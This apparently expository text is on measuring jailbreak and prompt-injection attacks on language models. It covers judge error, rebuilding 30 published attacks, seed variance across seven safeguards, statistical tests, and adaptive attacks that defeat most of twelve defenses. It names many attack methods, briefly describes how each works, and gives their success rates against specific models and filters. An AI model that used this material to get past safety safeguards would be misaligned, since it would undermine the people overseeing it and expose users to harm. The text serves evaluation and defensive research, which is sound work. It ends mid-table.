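Because error rates vary so much, Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check the judge on a small sample, such as 100 answers, for every new attack or defense. At a precision of 50%, 100 flagged answers give a margin of about 10 points either way, which is narrow enough to identify a badly failing judge but too wide to settle a close comparison.

Checking a judge only on a study's combined sample can miss a failure in one condition. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five of its errors were false alarms. But in one unusual control condition, it labeled 32.3% of answers harmful, far more than the raters did.

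Researchers could also drop the requests on which judges are least accurate. Schwinn and colleagues kept the 41 of their 100 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. (The paper gives both 57% and 53% as the starting point.) Some of the gain is probably luck, because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. With only such requests, researchers would also learn little about harms that are hard to recognize, such as subtle propaganda.

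### Why agreement between judges is not enough

A panel of judges may be a cheaper substitute for human labels, but its accuracy depends on how much the judges' mistakes overlap. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than a single judge.

Schwinn and colleagues found that the judges shared many mistakes. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right about only 17% to 30% of the answers that every other judge had mislabeled. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy on these answers would have been about the same as their overall accuracy.

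Erez and colleagues gained little from voting either. The majority vote of three language models agreed with GPT-5.2 on 88.1% of answers, compared with 89.3% for the best single model.

Agreement among judges was a much better guide to the human label in the study by Wan and colleagues. All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 GCG answers, and the published counts imply that the human label differed on at most seven of these. Most of the 928 were answers that every judge rated safe, whereas Schwinn's sample contained only answers that a judge had already flagged.

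A panel can therefore help choose which answers a person should check. In Wan's test, a person who read only the 112 disputed answers, 11% of the total, would have corrected nearly all the errors. This would work less well for Best-of-N, because its many tries can turn up answers that every judge on the panel mislabels.

### Whether there is a practical alternative

Beyer and colleagues also give reasons for accepting flawed judges. Language is ambiguous, so no set of rules will cover every answer, and researchers keep improving both their definitions and their judges. They call automated judges "the only practical and scalable approach available". One person spending 30 seconds on each answer would need about 22 years of full-time work to read the 5.27 million answers in their comparison.

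This is a good reason to use automated judges but a weak reason to leave them unchecked, because the human work needed for a check depends on the number of attacks and models, not the number of answers. Labeling 100 answers for each of the 250 combinations of attack and model in that comparison would take about 210 hours at the same speed, or a little over five weeks for one person. Checking a typical paper, with a few attacks and models, would take only a few days.

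## Thirty published attacks rebuilt from their papers

Researchers can rescore saved answers with a better judge, but to get new answers they first have to rebuild the attack from its paper. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from 26 papers. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average within 0.3 points of the published ones, but individual attacks differed by up to 20 points.

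### Plan, code and audit

Three agents rebuild each attack. The planner, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the whole paper, copies its prompts and lists the steps and settings. The coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5, turns this plan into a program. The auditor, GPT-5.1 Codex, compares the program with the plan line by line without running it, and sends it back to the coder until it finds no deviation or reaches the limit on rounds. Rebuilding an attack takes 28 minutes on average. The agents had the official code for 22 attacks and only the paper for the other eight.

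Fang and colleagues then ran each program under one setting from its paper, usually the one with the most recent GPT model in the main table. They kept the paper's test set and attack settings and, where possible, its judge. For the three papers that had relied on human judges, they used GPT-4o instead.

Errors in the plan are hard to catch because the coder is told not to read the paper and the auditor treats the plan as authoritative. The result of a reproduction can therefore depend heavily on which model reads the paper. Fang and colleagues tested this on GTA, an attack that presents requests as game-theory scenarios over several turns. When they replaced the planner model with Kimi K2.5, GTA's ASR on GPT-4o fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%.

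### A mean near zero

The mean gap between rebuilt and published ASR was +0.26 points, but overshoots and shortfalls cancel in that mean. Ignoring the sign, the average gap was 5.7 points. (The rates themselves imply 5.9, since three printed gaps don't match the rates beside them.) *Jailbreak Foundry* says in its plain-language summary that the rebuilt attacks "usually" matched the published rates, and 18 of the 30 did come within 5 points. The table shows the six that missed by more than 10 points.

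| Attack | Target and judge | Published ASR | Rebuilt ASR | Gap, in points | Repair attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM (masks harmful keywords in an encyclopedia-style text) | GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 | No |
| SATA-ELP (another version of SATA) | GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 | No |
| JailExpert (reuses experience from earlier attacks) | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 | No |
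| ReNeLLM (rewrites the request and nests it in a scenario) | GPT-4, GPT-4 | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 | No |
| SCP (starts with harmless text) | GPT-4, GPT-4 | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 | Yes |
| ISA (rewords the request to hide its intent) | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 | Yes |

Chance could explain much of the spread. Of the 23 rebuilt rates on AdvBench, 16 are multiples of 2%, which suggests that most tests used about 50 requests. If the published rates also came from about 50 requests each, chance alone could make them differ from the rebuilt rates by up to about 5 points on average.

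The 15 attacks with a published ASR of 90% or more scored 3.2 points lower on average when rebuilt, and the nine published below 80% scored 5.7 points higher. An attack published at 98% has little room to rise. Some of the highest published scores were probably also partly due to luck, which a second run would not repeat.

### Repairs in one direction

Fang and colleagues treated low and high scores differently. If a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the published rate, another agent, Claude Code, looked for the cause and patched the program. They kept the patched version only if its score was at least as high as before. They did not recheck attacks that scored 10 points too high, so the four large overshoots in the table remained. Those four add 2.1 points to the mean gap.

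Repairing six attacks reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points and raised the mean over all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points. Without the repairs, that mean would have been about −1.5.

Some of that improvement may be luck. Keeping the better of two runs raises the expected score even if the patch does nothing. For an attack with a true ASR of 84%, the average in this collection, the gain could be about 3 points on 50 requests. Choosing only attacks with a low first score increases the expected gain further, since an unlucky run tends to be followed by a better one. A fairer test would have rerun every attack with new seeds and examined results above the published scores as closely as those below them.

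Even an exact match would show only that a result can be repeated under the paper's own conditions. PAIR had a published ASR of 62% on GPT-4, and the rebuilt version reached 64%, both with GPT-4 as the judge. But in JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues measured 34% for PAIR on GPT-4, using different requests, up to 90 queries per request and Llama-3-70B as the judge.

### Details missing from the papers

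On average, attacks rebuilt with official code scored 2.0 points above the published rate, while those rebuilt from the paper alone scored 4.5 points below it. This comparison is rough because the two groups contain different attacks, and all three papers that used human judges are in the second group. Fang and colleagues therefore rebuilt five attacks both with and without the official code, all with GPT-4o as the target. The judge was GPT-4 for EquaCode and GPT-4o for the rest.

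| Attack | Published ASR | Rebuilt from the paper alone | Rebuilt with official code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode (equations and code completion) | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ABJ (disguises the request as an analysis task) | 82% | 82% | 87% |
| SATA-MLM | 68% | 53% | 88% |
| SATA-ELP | 48% | 54% | 64% |
| GTA | 100% | 51% | 100% |

Using the official code raised the ASR of all five attacks, by about 20 points on average. For four of them, however, the version built without it came closer to the published rate, so a higher ASR did not mean a more faithful copy. The researchers chose some of these attacks because their rebuilt versions had exceeded the published rates by the most, which probably exaggerates the pattern.

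Papers often leave default settings, prompt formatting, retries and the surrounding program structure unspecified, according to conference slides by Fang and colleagues. The official code for these attacks included longer descriptions of the model's role and strict markers for the format of its output. Such details can affect results as much as the missing space that weakened GCG on Llama 2.

The rebuilt SATA-MLM scored 20 points above its published result. Fang and colleagues attribute this partly to stronger retries, which left fewer invalid answers and early refusals. Two programs can follow the same written description and still give the attack different numbers of tries.

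The ASR also depends on how a program counts requests on which a model call fails for technical reasons. The coder's instructions exclude these requests from the calculation. If 36 of 50 requests succeed and five end in a technical failure, the ASR is 72% when the failures count as unsuccessful attacks and 80% when the program drops them. Some of the rebuilt rates look like the result of such exclusions. For example, the 87.8% rate for an attack called HILL fits 43 successes out of 49 requests, but no whole number of successes out of 50.

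For ISA, the repair agent found that the program's logic already matched the official code. Fang and colleagues suspect three causes of the 16-point gap: the message format, the default limit on answer length and the way the program passes text between its two rewriting steps. They did not test these one at a time. The gap could also be due to chance, because it is only 1.7 standard errors if both rates came from 50 requests.

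Comparing the code closely does not always predict the gap between rebuilt and published results either. Fang and colleagues scored four rebuilt attacks against the official code on eight criteria, with a maximum of 16 points. ReNeLLM scored 13 and overshot the published result by 13.5 percentage points, while TrojFill, which has the model fill in a template, scored 15 and fell 9.5 percentage points short. In one known difference, the rebuilt ReNeLLM fixes the temperature at 0.5, whereas the original draws a new one for each call.

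*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tried a range of documented settings on about 15 requests and kept the settings with the highest attack success rate (ASR), but could not reproduce some published rates. It cites newer target models and different definitions of success as possible reasons. Depending on the paper, an attack succeeds if the model merely doesn't refuse, makes a real attempt to answer, or actually provides what was requested. Maple and colleagues add that researchers who report how settings affect the ASR mostly do so to justify their choice of settings, rather than as part of the attack's result.

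### Whether the ranking survives

The original papers for seven of the attacks used the same test set (AdvBench), target (GPT-4o) and judge (GPT-4o), so their published success rates should be the easiest to compare.

| Attack | Published ASR | Rebuilt ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Response Attack, DRI version | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Response Attack, SRI version | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| PUZZLED (word puzzles) | 86.7% | 79.2% |
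| ABJ | 82.1% | 87.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% |

The three strongest attacks and the weakest one kept their ranks, but the middle three reversed their order. When rebuilt, those three had success rates within 9 points of each other, too close to rank with only about 50 requests.

Fang and colleagues compared all 30 attacks on AdvBench against ten models, with GPT-4o as the only judge. They left each attack's budget unchanged, so the number of tries still differed. The ranking depended strongly on the target model. TAP and AIM, which encodes words as positions in the alphabet, both had a published ASR of 94%. JAIL-CON-CIT, which interleaves a harmful task with another one, had 92%. On GPT-5.1, TAP and AIM scored 0% and JAIL-CON-CIT scored 94%. But on GPT-OSS-120B, JAIL-CON-CIT also scored 0%, while Mousetrap, with a lower published ASR of 87%, reached 82%.

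Fang and colleagues also conclude that the best type of attack depends on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's answers averaged 71.5%, and attacks that try independent variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with averages of 26.8% and 50.9%. But only five attacks try independent variants, and two of them are versions of JAIL-CON, which scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three must have averaged about 24%, so the order reversed only because of JAIL-CON.

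These results cannot isolate the judge's influence because the target also changed. Nguyen and colleagues kept the targets fixed. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the attacks with three judges: a list of refusal phrases, the classifier from Huang's study of decoding settings, and Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives the average ASR across the three targets for five of the attacks.

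| Attack | Answers generated per request | Refusal phrases | Huang's classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 4 | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | Up to 9 | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Rewriting | Up to 25 | 88% | 15% | 23% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1 | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasive prompts | 5 | 62% | 7% | 53% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks when answers were scored by refusal phrases and last when they were scored by Qwen3-30B. One reason is that 31 of the 50 answers selected from Vicuna only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help with the request. Persuasive prompts rose from seventh to first. With only 50 requests per target, small differences in the table mean little, but chance cannot explain changes this large.

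Changing the budget could also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, rewriting at first led DeepInception by 32 points, but it trailed by 50 points after Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five answers per request. They had also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not be the only cause of the reversal.

### Targets that change

A faithful copy of an attack can still give a different result if the target has changed. JailbreakBench, from 2024, is an early example. Its results differed by 1 to 3 points between hosted and local copies of open models, but shifted much more on OpenAI's models.

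Chao and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes on Vicuna, then sent the finished prompts to OpenAI's models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the attack success rate was 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. After they released the prompts, GCG's success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%. Nearly all of the drop must have come from GPT-3.5, since the rate on GPT-4 was already that low. Luck in the search cannot explain the drop, because the prompts were already finished. They suspect that OpenAI patched the weakness. They had used a dated version, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, so even a precise model name may not guarantee the same behavior later.

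Repeating the test after the drop could not have shown whether the original 47% was correct, but the answers saved in JailbreakBench can. For leaderboard entries, the benchmark also records the test date and whether the model ran locally or through a service.

Sometimes the target model becomes unavailable. The MLCommons team chose ten models for its benchmark but could test only eight, because the hosting company Together AI changed its catalog shortly afterward. Researchers with enough hardware can still run the two missing models, which have open weights, but outsiders cannot run a proprietary model once its company withdraws it.

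## Seven safeguards compared, and the same attack run three times

Two defenses rarely get the same attack success rate (ASR), even if neither is better. To tell a real difference from luck, researchers need to know how much the results vary when only the seed changes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran the same attack three times against a model without any defense and three times against the same model behind each of seven safeguards. Six of the safeguards changed the ASR by 9 percentage points or less. The seventh reduced it from 74% to 3%, but did much worse against a different attack.

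### One search against seven safeguards

The main target was Vicuna-7B, tested on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. The attack was a genetic search, which improves a population of prompts by recombining and altering the best ones. Each prompt combined sentences from a fixed pool of 30, such as ones that might introduce a role-play, with the harmful request at the end. The search ran for 30 generations with 24 prompts in each, and favored prompts that made the model more likely to begin by complying. It ranked any prompt that a filter would block below every prompt the filter would let through.

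For each request, a language model using the StrongREJECT instructions judged one answer to the final prompt five times, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows rates averaged over the three runs.

| Safeguard | How it works | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds a system prompt that encourages refusals | 75% |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies the target's activations in an early layer | 75% |
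| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks prompts with unusual tokens | 74% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the target's activations in a middle layer | 73% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts that contain a stretch of improbable text | 72% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Alters characters in four copies of the prompt, then returns an answer from the majority, whether refusals or not | 65% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate 8-billion-parameter model to check prompts and answers | 3% |

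Every search had its own seed. In an earlier version of the study, searches against different safeguards shared one stream of random numbers. If two safeguards blocked nothing and left the search's objective unchanged, the search took the same steps against both, so the shared random numbers made their results agree.

### The same rate from different requests

To compare runs request by request, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no outcomes:

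φ = (b − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two runs and b is the share of requests that succeeded in both. φ is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if they succeed on exactly the same requests.

For the three pairs of runs without a safeguard, φ was 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. If two such runs both have an ASR of 74%, then b = 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%.

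| | Second run succeeds | Second run fails |
|---|---|---|
| First run succeeds | 67% | 7% |
| First run fails | 7% | 19% |

About 15% of the requests change outcome, although the ASR is identical. If the runs were unrelated, 38% would change.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, found the same pattern with a different attack, in which a language model had ten tries at each request. They tested 100 HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5-7B with two seeds. The ASR, counting a request as a success if any of the ten tries worked, was 72% with both seeds when there was no defense and 48% with both seeds when there was one. About a quarter of the requests changed outcome between seeds, but the changes canceled out.

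The judge accounts for only a small part of the disagreement between runs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared two sets of verdicts on the same answers, φ averaged 0.93. At an ASR of 74%, this means about 3% of requests change label, compared with 15% when the attack itself runs again. Decoding also contributes, since 6.3% of answers changed when the model processed the same prompts again in different batches, even with greedy decoding.

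If each request has its own success probability and the runs are independent, the φ between runs also equals the share of the variance that comes from differences between requests. Here that share is 62%, and the other 38% comes from the runs. Unlimited reruns would therefore narrow the confidence interval for new requests by about 21%, somewhat more than the 14% that Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems. For a fixed set of 100 requests, the ASR of a single run has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points.

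### Do the safeguards fail together?

Developers often stack safeguards, hoping one will catch what another misses. This works best if the safeguards fail on different requests. For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which on its own would suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

But two runs of the attack without any safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. The two probes, the most similar pair of safeguards, were only 0.026 higher, and the confidence intervals for individual pairs were typically about 0.34 wide. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore found no evidence that any two safeguards fail together more often than two runs without a safeguard succeed together. Much of the correlation arises because some requests are easier to break than others. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard removed 71% of the average correlation.

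They say that no pair is distinguishable from the figure for reruns, but this is true only of the 15 pairs without the guard model. For the six pairs that include it, φ was far lower, between 0.01 and 0.11. These low values are not evidence that the guard complements the other safeguards. The guard failed on only 3% of attempts and each of the others failed on at least 65%, so φ could not exceed about 0.13 even if another safeguard failed every time the guard did.

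Two runs would not have been enough to establish the baseline. After two runs, φ was 0.66 and no pair exceeded it, but the third run lowered the average to 0.62, and five pairs were slightly above that. The baseline was even less stable on Llama-2-7B, where the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, so a few changed outcomes could change φ substantially. Its three φ values were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. Again, no pair exceeded the baseline from the first two runs, but eight exceeded the baseline from all three, although none by more than the baseline itself varied.

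### Two defenses at 50% and 40%

Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 requests against one defense and on 40 of 100 different requests against another. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.07,

or 7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from −4 to 24 points (p ≈ 0.15), so the second defense could be much better or slightly worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, researchers would need about 385 requests per defense. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation.

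Testing both defenses on the same requests is more informative, because neither can benefit from an easier set. Miller gives the standard error for this case:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2·r·SE₁·SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates and r is the correlation between outcomes on the same request. With r = 0.6, close to the values for most pairs of safeguards, the standard error falls from 7 to 4.4 points, and the 10-point difference becomes significant (p ≈ 0.02).

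The next table shows how much using several seeds would add. The calculation averages each request's outcomes over the runs and assumes the correlation of 0.62 that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured between runs of the same attack.

| Requests | Runs per defense | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate ones each | 1 | 7.0 points | 14 points |
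| 100 separate ones each | 3 | 6.0 points | 12 points |
| The same 100 | 1 | 4.4 points | 9 points |
| The same 100 | 3 | 2.7 points | 5 points |

Rerunning the attack helps little when two safeguards are tested on different requests, because most of the error comes from one set of requests being easier than the other. Using the same requests for both removes most of that error, and what remains comes mainly from variation between runs, which averaging can reduce. Combining shared requests with reruns therefore reduces the error much more than either does alone.

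Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in tests of ability. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to be told apart if the comparison ignores that they faced the same problems. The threshold falls to 8 points when the comparison matches results problem by problem, and to 2 to 4 points when it also averages over many answers per problem. Wang's data contain no attacks, so the gain may differ for red-teaming.

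The perturbation aggregator's ASR of 65% has a confidence interval from 59% to 70%, which overlaps slightly with the undefended model's interval of 69% to 79%. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. Alotaibi and Ahmed used McNemar's test, which counts only the attempts whose outcomes differed with and without the aggregator. In 43 of 300 attempts the attack succeeded only without the aggregator, and in 15 it succeeded only with it. If the aggregator had no effect, each of these 58 attempts would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely (p = 0.0003).

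A single run would probably not have shown a statistically significant difference. A third of those counts would be about 14 and 5, which gives p ≈ 0.06. Testing each of the three runs separately and reporting the smallest p-value would give a result below 0.05 about 14% of the time even if the defense had no effect, assuming the tests were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed avoided this by combining the runs in one test.

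Their p-value applies to these 100 requests. It is probably too small for a claim about new requests, because it treats the 300 attempts as independent. Averaging each request's three outcomes before comparing the defenses avoids this problem, and Miller recommends this for repeated answers. If the attack used a universal suffix, each defense would still need several independent searches.

Testing two defenses on the same requests also helps less when they fail on different ones. Bayoumi and colleagues gave their attacker ten tries at each of 300 HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5-7B. The ASR was 60.3% against a self-reminder, which tells the model to decline harmful requests, and 56.7% against spotlighting, which puts the user's message between delimiters and tells the model to treat it as data. Their test, which ignored the pairing, gave p = 0.36. They report that 73% of the requests broken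 under spotlighting were also broken under the self-reminder, which implies that about 57 requests were broken only under the self-reminder and 46 only under spotlighting. McNemar's test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.3, so it remains unclear which defense is stronger.

### Many comparisons and two-part claims

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models with 250 prompts each and reports significant differences for 14 of the 21 pairs, without correcting for the number of tests. With 21 tests at the 5% threshold, we would expect about one significant difference by chance even if all seven models were equally safe. Most of the 14 differences are therefore probably real, but some of those with p-values just below 5% may not be.

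One correction in *evalci* is Holm's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 21 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/21 (about 0.0024), the next below 0.05/20, and so on. The method stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the company's o1 model both complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than existing models. Beyer and colleagues checked this claim by comparing o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the paper's public test sets. The difference on harmful requests was significant when the automated judge labeled the responses, but not when humans did.

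The evidence on harmless requests was inconclusive. The test set, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart that o1 answered 232 of them and Claude 222, a difference of 4 percentage points (p ≈ 0.12). They conclude that the public tests alone would not support the two-part claim. They still consider the paper's findings sound, because OpenAI also ran larger internal tests.

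Their calculation treats the two models' results as independent samples, although both models received the same 250 prompts. The difference would be significant (p ≈ 0.002) if Claude refused all 18 prompts that o1 refused and ten more, but not (p ≈ 0.18) if o1's 18 refusals and Claude's 28 were on entirely different prompts. Publishing the outcome for each prompt would let readers answer such questions without rerunning the models.

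### From 3% to 19% with a different attack

The guard model's advantage in the genetic search was far too large to be due to chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the whole experiment with a rewriting attack similar to PAIR. This attack tested only 24 prompts per request, compared with about 720 for the genetic search.

With a much smaller budget, the ASR against the undefended model fell from 74% to 22%, but the ASR against the guard model rose from 3% to 19% (22%, 17% and 19% in the three runs). Of the 300 attempts against the guard model, 55 succeeded only with the rewriting attack and 6 only with the genetic search. The guard seems to have recognized the genetic search's stock sentences as a jailbreak, whereas in the rewriting attack, the attacking model reworded the request itself until it looked harmless.

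The rewriting attempts failed 81% of the time against the guard and 78% of the time without any safeguard, a difference that chance could explain. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 81% to argue that the guard was still useful. The refusal prompt had been useless against the genetic search, but it had the lowest ASR against rewriting, at 7%.

The likelihood filter's results depended even more on the attack. When every request carried the same GCG suffix, the filter blocked all 100 prompts, because such suffixes are improbable text. It blocked none of the 100 prompts from the genetic search, which were ordinary sentences.

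The starting point of the search also affected the comparison. Each search against a safeguard started with the prompts from the undefended search and improved them further, so these prompts went through more optimization than those used on the undefended model. This made little difference on Vicuna, where the first search had nearly reached the best possible value of its objective. But on Llama 2, the ASR was 15% without a safeguard and 50% with the perturbation aggregator, so the defense appeared to make the model much less safe.

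Most of that gap came from the prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the prompts from the aggregator search to the undefended Llama 2, the ASR was 42%. The same prompts had an ASR of 53% with the aggregator, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The undefended model had looked safer partly because the search against it had found less effective prompts.

### Twelve defenses against stronger attacks

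Most papers that propose a defense test it with old attack prompts or with a standard search that ignores how the defense works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted stronger attacks to 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The defenses fall into four groups.

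- **Prompts:** Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text) and RPO (which adds an optimized safety prompt).
- **Training on known attacks:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- **Filters:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- **Secret checks:** Data Sentinel, which tests whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading suspicious text, and MELON, which runs an agent a second time with a harmless task and looks for repeated actions.

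Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. One was GCG, which they applied only to RPO. In another, a language model proposed prompts and learned from their scores through reinforcement learning. A third used a language model to revise earlier attempts and kept a varied pool of the best ones. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes.

On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attack reached an ASR of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. GCG reached 96% against RPO. The reinforcement-learning attack also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, and against Data Sentinel it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with an accuracy of more than 80%. The ASR against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with a fixed attack to 96% with the revising search.

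The table gives results for prompt injections against AI agents. Nasr and colleagues used 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a test set for agents that use tools such as email and calendars. The fixed attack was a standard text. The revising search could make up to 800 queries per task and needed only one success. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the hidden instructions.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
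|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON appeared to protect Gemini completely against the fixed attack. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so it could not show whether any of the defenses helped there.

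Nasr and colleagues caution that they did not set out to rank the defenses. Their results do not fully support their statement that prompt-based defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's ASR from 75% to 47%. With 80 tasks, that drop is nearly four standard errors, so luck in the individual searches is unlikely to explain it. But on Gemini and two Llama-based models, Spotlighting made almost no difference.

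The search could have been stronger. Nasr and colleagues ran it once per task without restarts, and they note that results varied a lot between runs. As with image classifiers, restarting the search would probably let it succeed on more tasks. In 29 scenarios that people also attacked, the search succeeded on 69%, while at least one person succeeded on every one. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%.

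### Stronger attacks matter more than seeds

In these studies, changing the attack moved the ASR far more than changing the seed did.

| What changed | Study | Change in ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Alotaibi and Ahmed, no safeguard | Standard deviation of about 4 points between two runs |
| Seed | Bayoumi and colleagues | 0 points in both comparisons |
| Genetic search to rewriting attack | Alotaibi and Ahmed, guard model | +16 points |
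| Fixed prompt to ten tries | Bayoumi and colleagues | +8 to +40 points |
| Fixed prompt to search with up to 800 queries | Nasr and colleagues | +47 to +98 points |

The stronger attacks in the last two rows had more tries and could also learn from the replies. Bayoumi and colleagues separated the two effects on 100 requests by hiding the replies from the attacker. On the undefended Qwen model, the ASR rose from 33% with a fixed prompt to 70% with ten tries, and to 72% when the attacker could also read the replies. With their own defense, which combines spotlighting, a self-reminder and a check of the answer, the three rates were 11%, 41% and 48%. Most of the increase came from trying again with new prompts, though some of the increase may be judge error, which builds up over repeated tries.

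Extra tries can also reveal differences between defenses that a fixed test misses. On Llama 3.1 8B with fixed prompts, spotlighting scored 7.0% and the self-reminder 8.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant even with 300 requests (p = 0.64). With ten tries, spotlighting rose to 31.3% and the self-reminder to only 16.3%. More seeds could have made the fixed-prompt rates more precise, but would not have revealed this gap.

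Seeds still matter when the differences are small. A 5-point gap between two defenses tested on 100 requests could easily disappear or reverse in the next run. But variation between seeds can't plausibly explain a change in ASR from 2% to 96%, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the results of Nasr and colleagues.

### When a small sample is enough

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small test sets can be enough if the effect is large, and that small sets let researchers with little computing power try new ideas. They cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used only 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model reach very high success rates.

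If an attack succeeds on 45 of 50 requests, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 78%, which is more than enough to refute a claim of near-perfect protection. Even ten requests would have been enough to show that the guard model helped against the genetic search. If 7 of 10 attacks succeeded without the guard and none succeeded with it, the difference would be significant (p ≈ 0.003).

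A small sample is much less useful for showing that a defense is safe. If all 50 attempts at an attack fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 7%. A large difference between defenses also may not hold for other attacks. The guard model's 71-point advantage was statistically secure, but it shrank to 3 points when the attacker rewrote the requests. Testing more requests or seeds with the genetic search would not have exposed this weakness.

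## Safety claims in system cards and government tests

AI companies publish many of their attack results in system cards, which are test reports that accompany new models. Government bodies run similar tests. Readers may take a result to mean that a particular attack succeeds at a certain rate, that one model is safer than another, or that attackers will rarely succeed. Each of these claims needs different evidence. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that outsiders should be able to follow the steps from a measured behavior to a safety claim.

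### What testers disclose

In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports several attack tests, most of them prompt injections against AI agents. One test reused attacks that people had written for public competitions. Others used Shade, an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models on the same scenarios. Anthropic upgraded Claude Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

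*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes prompt injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. CAISI's 2026 follow-up, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, covers a contest in which more than 400 people attacked 13 models.

In the table, "not stated" means that the detail does not accompany the published result.

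| Claim | Attack | Attempts | Decoding settings | Judge | Repeat runs | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
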